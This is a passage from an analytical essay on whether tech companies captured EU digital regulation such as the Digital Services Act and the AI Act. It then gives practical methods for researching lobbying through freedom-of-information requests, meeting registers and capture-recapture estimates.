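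Kausche and Weiss argue that governments, the Commission and civil rights groups all wanted strict rules at the start, and even Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for regulation. Yet the final law left the platforms' own terms of use as the most important rules for users and the platforms themselves to do most of the enforcing. They say that the companies replaced "liability" with "responsibility" on the reform agenda and presented themselves as neutral providers of technical solutions. Officials depended on the platforms to run the system and knew less than the platforms did about how it worked.

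This is stronger evidence than a single match, because it offers a mechanism and follows the argument over two years. But how well the platforms did depends on what the law is compared with. They did well compared with the early promises of a new "constitution" for the internet, but lost ground compared with the e-commerce directive of 2000, which the Act updated, since the largest now have to assess their risks and can be fined up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. Kausche and Weiss acknowledge this improvement and call the outcome a "weak form" of capture.

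The liability protection may also have survived for reasons other than lobbying. The 2000 directive already shielded platforms from liability for users' posts until they knew that a post was illegal, so the companies were defending existing law. European Digital Rights, which campaigned for strict regulation, also wanted to keep limited liability, because platforms that fear lawsuits tend to delete lawful posts. Legislators could have kept the protection for that reason alone. The case for capture would be much stronger if an internal Commission paper showed that officials had planned to remove the protection and dropped the plan after meeting Google or Meta.

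Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) claims that lobbying by two start-ups, France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha, "tipped the scales" on general-purpose AI in the AI Act by winning over their governments. The timing is consistent with this claim but doesn't prove it. In 2022, before Mistral existed, France proposed duties for providers of such systems. In November 2023, a few months after Mistral was founded, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing untested rules for foundation models and proposing codes of conduct instead.

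But ChatGPT also appeared between those two dates, which gave governments their own reason to worry about falling behind the United States. The three governments got only part of what they wanted, because the final Act has binding duties as well as a code of practice. Mistral's letters to French ministers and successive drafts of the French position could show whether the company changed the government's mind or supported a view the government already held.

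### The case that the records overstate it

Studies that count wins and losses across many laws find less business power than collections of lobby papers suggest. In *When and why does business lose*, Dür, Patrick Bernhagen and David Marshall examined the positions of more than 1,000 non-state actors on 70 laws that the Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010, and found that business was less successful overall than citizen groups. On EU copyright reform, Michael Kemmerling concludes in *Saving the internet* that early claims about the power of platforms were exaggerated.

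Gorwa and colleagues explain why campaigners' reports give a different impression. Lobbying watchdogs concentrate on controversies in which companies seem to have got their way, and say less about cases in which officials turned them down. They might also miss companies that lobby for tougher rules. During the talks on the Digital Services Act, for example, Spotify contacted the office of the Commission's president on behalf of a new coalition of app makers and publishers that wanted stronger rules for companies such as Apple. If the EU had adopted such rules, few people would have called the result capture, even though a company had asked for them.

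The figures for 2008 to 2010 start with the Commission's proposals, so they exclude whatever business achieved while officials were drafting, as well as laws that lobbying stopped the Commission from proposing. They also predate the AI Act by more than a decade. They are better evidence against the claim that business usually wins than against a claim about one clause.

The AI Act is consistent with both sets of findings. Companies lost the most visible dispute, over binding duties on general-purpose models, but did better on some details. The collected papers therefore don't support the claim that companies dictated the law. Companies probably influenced particular provisions, but the published records don't prove it for any one of them.

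Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall also found that business can protect its interests when few other groups are fighting over a proposal or when the Parliament's role is limited. The Parliament has a limited role in much of the work that follows the AI Act. It does not vote on harmonised standards, the Code of Practice or implementing acts, and fewer journalists cover these than covered the trilogues. If the pattern from 2008 to 2010 still holds, requests for the Commission's comments on draft standards are more likely to turn up evidence of influence than another search through the papers on the Act itself.

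## How should a researcher collect and report such records?

A researcher may want to find out whether companies influenced the Commission's comments on the draft AI standards. The records will be incomplete because officials will withhold some and will never have made others, but the researcher's own choices, such as which companies to name in a request, also bias the evidence. A fixed procedure can reduce the bias from those choices and let readers see the bias that remains. Social scientists have written little about how to do this. In 2019 Kevin Walby and Alex Luscombe edited *Freedom of Information and Social Science Research Design* partly because scholars had no "how-to manual" for making such requests and analysing the results.

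### Two lists before the first request

The researcher should start with a list of decisions, giving the date of each draft, what changed in it and who could have changed it. The researcher should also list contacts from the same months, using officials' published meetings, ministers' diaries and press reports. Together, the lists show which contacts came shortly before a change and which department probably holds the file. The next step is to request records of every contact in the chosen months, or of a random sample if there are too many. Requesting only records of meetings with Google or OpenAI would repeat the slant of the existing collections.

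*The UK Freedom of Information Act (2000) in healthcare research* (Fowler, Agha and colleagues, 2013) reviews 16 British health studies that used requests. It recommends forming a hypothesis before the data arrive, because critics accuse researchers of "fact fishing". A researcher studying lobbying would therefore decide beforehand which documents would count as evidence against influence, such as a draft that already contained the company's wording before its letter arrived.

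Some records will already be public. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* (2024) requires European Commission managers from heads of unit upwards to publish the date, place and subject of each meeting with lobbyists within two weeks, along with minutes of the main points. The duty began in January 2025, too late for the AI Act but in time for the standards review and the Digital Omnibus. Clifton-Sprigg and colleagues advise searching authorities' earlier replies to requests as well. Unnecessary requests cost public money. Fowler and colleagues calculated that the 1,732 requests in their review would have cost the health service more than £450,000 if each had used half the legal cost limit.

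### Writing the request and choosing whom to ask

In November 2025 Clément Pouré asked the Commission for all documents on three meetings with the French AI company Mistral, giving the date and the officials' names for each. The Commission split the request into three files, and its research, industry and justice departments each extended the deadline from 4 December to 6 January. The research department sent him the minutes of one meeting. The justice department sent the briefing that officials had prepared for another meeting and a message about arranging that meeting. The briefing was more useful because the Commission now has to publish minutes anyway. Requests about recent meetings should name briefings and follow-up emails, and ask for attachments. Lauber (2022), in *Why FOI requests are a powerful but under-used research tool*, reports that some of the most helpful documents arrive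 as attachments the applicant did not ask for.

Brooks (2023), in *Access to document laws as an advocacy tool*, reminds applicants that the right covers documents, not information. Officials must deal with a request for the comments they sent on a draft standard in February 2025, but they need not answer the question "Why did you object to this draft standard?" Applicants should also apply quickly, because the Commission's mail system deletes unregistered emails after six months.

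Oltmann, Knox and colleagues (2015), in *Using open records laws for research purposes*, sent a simple request to 1,261 schools and libraries in Massachusetts and a more complex one to 351 in Alabama. The Massachusetts request covered complaints about books and other media, plus the policies for handling them, and 89.7 per cent of institutions replied. The Alabama request covered complaints over a much longer period, plus contracts and settings for internet filters, and 54.4 per cent replied. The simpler wording probably helped, but Massachusetts law also sets a ten-day deadline while Alabama's sets none, so the effect of the wording can't be separated from that of the law.

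The reply rates also don't show how many institutions sent documents. Only 22 did in Massachusetts, compared with 161 in Alabama, where the request covered policies that most institutions have. The team had also written to individual schools in Massachusetts, although school districts make the decisions, so some of the 1,091 replies of "no documents" may have come from offices that would never have held any.

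Sending the same wording to several bodies makes their files easier to compare. Luscombe and Walby (2020), in *Policing Studies and the Use of Freedom of Information Requests*, describe how Pasternak and Schabus sent four ministries in British Columbia, Canada, the same request about their response to a Supreme Court ruling on Indigenous land rights, then compared the files with the province's public statements. Clifton-Sprigg and colleagues suggest testing the wording on one or two bodies first. When the request is for figures, they also suggest enclosing an empty table so that the answers come back in one format.

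Researchers disagree about whether to ask informally first. Several institutions told Oltmann and colleagues that the formal request had seemed suspicious or awkward, and that they would have shared the material without one. But one study in the review by Fowler and colleagues got an 11 per cent response to a simple letter and an 83 per cent response after a request under the Act. In the EU, an informal question starts no deadline and gives no right of appeal, so it is a poor way to get a file, though a good way to find out which department holds it.

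### Refusals, appeals and the log

A refusal is evidence of how open the authority is, but not of what the withheld documents contain. Lauber reports the view of experienced requesters that "even non- or partial responses are findings". A Commission refusal may list withheld documents only by category, so the applicant should ask for a list giving each document's date, author and type, and the exception that officials applied to it.

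The researcher should log each request's exact wording, its deadlines, the number of documents released in full, released in part and refused, and the result of any appeal. Pouré's request would need three entries because three departments handled it. The researcher should also set the outcome categories before the first reply arrives. Oltmann and colleagues changed theirs between the two states. In the same table, they recorded most of the Massachusetts institutions that failed to acknowledge the request in time as "withdrawn", and the silent ones in Alabama as "awaiting acknowledgement". A log of requests about lobbying should have separate categories for silence, a reply that no document exists, and a refusal to release one.

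Appeals bring in more documents, but they can bias the collection. A researcher who contests refusals of company letters but accepts refusals of government papers will end up with too many company letters. Appealing every refusal, or a random selection if time is short, avoids this. In *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, a study of software in English hospitals, the researchers challenged every exemption hospitals claimed. If a hospital then reversed its refusal, they still used the date of the first refusal as its response date. A study of the Commission should record both the date of the first refusal and the date of any later release, since the wait for an appeal can determine whether a document arrives before the vote.

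*Mapping the gaps*, a study of pain services for cancer patients in England, did not complain about late replies, because the hospitals might have been under clinical pressure. It sent one reminder after three months, and 90 per cent eventually replied. That was considerate, but a Commission department that refuses to release a lobbyist's letter has less claim to the same patience.

A project should still produce a result if the main request fails. In *The law of diminishing returns?*, Hawkins, Brooks and colleagues (2023) report that British authorities are applying exemptions more strictly, and they suspect that researchers elsewhere face the same barriers.

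### Public request platforms

AsktheEU, which Access Info runs, sends a request to the right EU institution and publishes the whole exchange, including the documents. FragDenStaat offers a similar service for German authorities, and WhatDoTheyKnow for British ones. Brooks recommends AsktheEU because it also sends automatic reminders and lets applicants look up earlier requests.

Published requests and replies let other people check a study. Anyone who reads Pouré's request can see that he asked about one company, so his documents can't show who else the same commissioners met. Another researcher can send the same request later, when an exception may no longer apply, and compare the replies. Readers can also check whether a refusal was as broad as the applicant says.

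Competitors and the companies concerned can follow a published request while it is running, though a professional version of AsktheEU lets users delay publication. The applicant's message also goes online, so it should not contain a home address.

AsktheEU relies on applicants to mark whether a reply contained what they wanted. Because Pouré had not done this, his request appears with an unknown outcome even though documents are attached to it. Anyone calculating success rates from the site should read the replies and reclassify them.

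Researchers who apply by email can put the correspondence in a public repository. Many of the files that the American group US Right to Know has obtained are in the Industry Documents Library at the University of California, San Francisco. According to Lauber, academics have published fourteen peer-reviewed articles using documents the group obtained. These academics benefit from the group's years of persistent requests, but their evidence is limited by what the group chose to ask for, so they need its request letters as well as the documents.

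### What other sources add

Half of the 48 policing studies that Luscombe and Walby reviewed relied on requested records alone. Of the 24 that also used other sources, 18 added public material such as newspaper articles and government reports. Researchers who study lobbying need outside sources more, because the institution a lobbyist visits also decides what to release about the visit.

| Source | What it adds to requested records | Main weakness |
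|---|---|---|
| Meeting lists | Contacts that nobody asked about | Informal contacts are missing |
| Consultation replies | Demands of groups that never got a meeting | Companies may ask for something different in private |
| Interviews | Phone calls, and officials' reasons for a change | Poor memory and self-interest |
| Leaks | Positions that governments took behind closed doors | Somebody chose what to leak |

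Consultation replies are the best way to balance records dominated by company letters, because they come from everyone who took part and not only from the companies an applicant thought of. They can also be studied in their own right. *Commercial use of evidence in public health policy* (Lauber, McGee and Gilmore, 2021), for example, examined the food industry's submissions to global consultations on preventing chronic disease. If a researcher also obtains a company's private letter on the same subject, comparing it with the company's consultation reply shows what the company was unwilling to ask for in public.

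Interviews are most useful after the documents arrive. An official who sees a dated draft can explain a specific sentence in it, which is easier to check than a general opinion about lobbying. A follow-up question can also catch mistakes. For *Who is providing pain care?* (2026), Macgregor, Seenan and colleagues sent the same questions to all 14 regional health boards in Scotland. One of the 13 replies had a blank answer, and the missing text appeared to be under another heading. A contact at the board supplied the correct version.

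In the same study, boards with a manager for pain services tended to report more staff and more patient groups. The manager may have improved the service, or may just have been better placed to answer the request. Requests to ministries are probably biased in the same way, since a ministry that keeps good files can look more heavily lobbied than one that doesn't.

### What the EU meeting lists cover

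Kergueno (2025), in *New data, more corporate access?*, an analysis for Transparency International EU, reports that Commission officials declared 5,813 meetings with lobby organisations between December 2024 and early April 2025, compared with 2,183 in a similar period of the previous Commission. By then, new rules required about 1,100 more officials to publish their meetings, so the increase is not evidence that lobbying grew.

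Of the 5,813 meetings, 492 (8.5 per cent) mentioned digital policy. That figure depends on how officials described their meetings, because the Commission stopped sorting them by topic in 2024. A meeting listed under "competitiveness" that turned to the AI Act may not be among the 492. The database also counts each organisation separately, so a single meeting with four companies adds four to the total. The *EU Policy Engagement Index*, from the research platform EUmatrix, counted more than 7,000 declared engagements for roughly the same months. Researchers who cite any such total have to explain what it counts. Transparency International EU's *About Integrity Watch EU* tells researchers to confirm findings from its database on the institutions' own websites.

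The European Commission's rules on listing meetings leave out staff below head of unit, spontaneous or purely social encounters, and meetings with national governments. They also exempt meetings held to answer a direct and specific request from the Commission for facts, data or expertise. This last exemption could matter a lot for technology rules, because the Commission described its contacts with Thorn as expertise and OpenAI said it had briefed officials at their request. Officials who see a meeting as an answer to such a request could leave it off the list.

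The Parliament's lists are harder to use because members record the same organisation under different names. Kergueno (2026), in *Who really has the EU's ear?*, counted 63,518 declared meetings from June 2024 to late April 2026, but only slightly over half of the members use the official names listed in the EU's lobby register. Transparency International EU, for example, can appear under at least three names. Researchers have to merge these variants before they can say who met whom most often.

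### Estimating the meetings nobody has seen

A researcher with two incomplete lists of meetings can use their overlap to estimate roughly how many meetings are missing from both. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. Suppose a request yields records of 40 meetings about a draft law and a register lists 50, with 25 meetings on both lists. The request covered half of the registered meetings. If it also covered half of all the meetings that took place, there were about 80 in total. Together the lists contain 65 different meetings (40 + 50 − 25), so about 15 would be missing from both.

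Chance alone makes this uncertain. With numbers this small, the usual 95 per cent range for the total runs from about 67 to 92.

The calculation also assumes that being on one list does not make a meeting more likely to be on the other, which is rarely true of EU meetings. An appointment in a commissioner's office produces a register entry, minutes and a briefing, while a conversation at a conference may produce nothing. If formal meetings are more likely to appear on each list, the lists overlap more than they would by chance. The formula divides by the overlap, so the estimate is too low. In an extreme case, the estimated 80 meetings would be only the formal ones, and another 40 informal meetings could never have appeared on either list. The true total would then be 120, with 55 unseen instead of 15.

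Poor matching has the opposite effect. If the researcher misses five of the shared meetings because the two lists name the company differently, the overlap falls to 20 and the estimate rises to 100. The researcher therefore needs to clean the lists first, using the date, the official and the organisation.

This estimate needs a separate request that gives only a subject and a period, such as "records of meetings with companies about Article 6 between March and June", and leaves officials to find the meetings. If a researcher instead copies 50 meetings from the register and asks for the documents on each, nearly every meeting will be on both lists, and the formula will suggest that almost none are missing, even if many are. A third list, such as the leaked calendars that revealed Uber's undeclared meetings, can show whether the first two miss the same kind of contact.

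### What a paper should report

Macgregor and colleagues note that no reporting guideline exists for studies based on FOI requests. They used five points from Fowler and colleagues, who had proposed that papers state which bodies the researchers asked, what they asked, how many replied and how fast, the reasons for refusals and the amount of data received. Without such details, readers can't judge how typical a success is. The 16 studies in the 2013 review got full answers to 86 per cent of their requests, but researchers who got little may never have published. The five points were meant for health research, which mostly asks for figures, and a study of lobbying needs a longer list:

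- the full wording of each request, the body that received it and the dates, with a link to the correspondence if it is public
- how the researcher chose the companies, meetings and months
- how many documents officials released in full, released in part and refused, with company and government papers counted separately
- the grounds for each refusal, and how often officials said that no document existed or did not reply
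- which refusals the researcher appealed and what the appeals produced
- where any other documents came from, and who selected them
- how the researcher counted and matched meetings, and the assumptions behind any estimate of missing ones
- documents that weaken the paper's argument
- any connection between the researcher and the bodies asked, the companies concerned or groups campaigning on the rule
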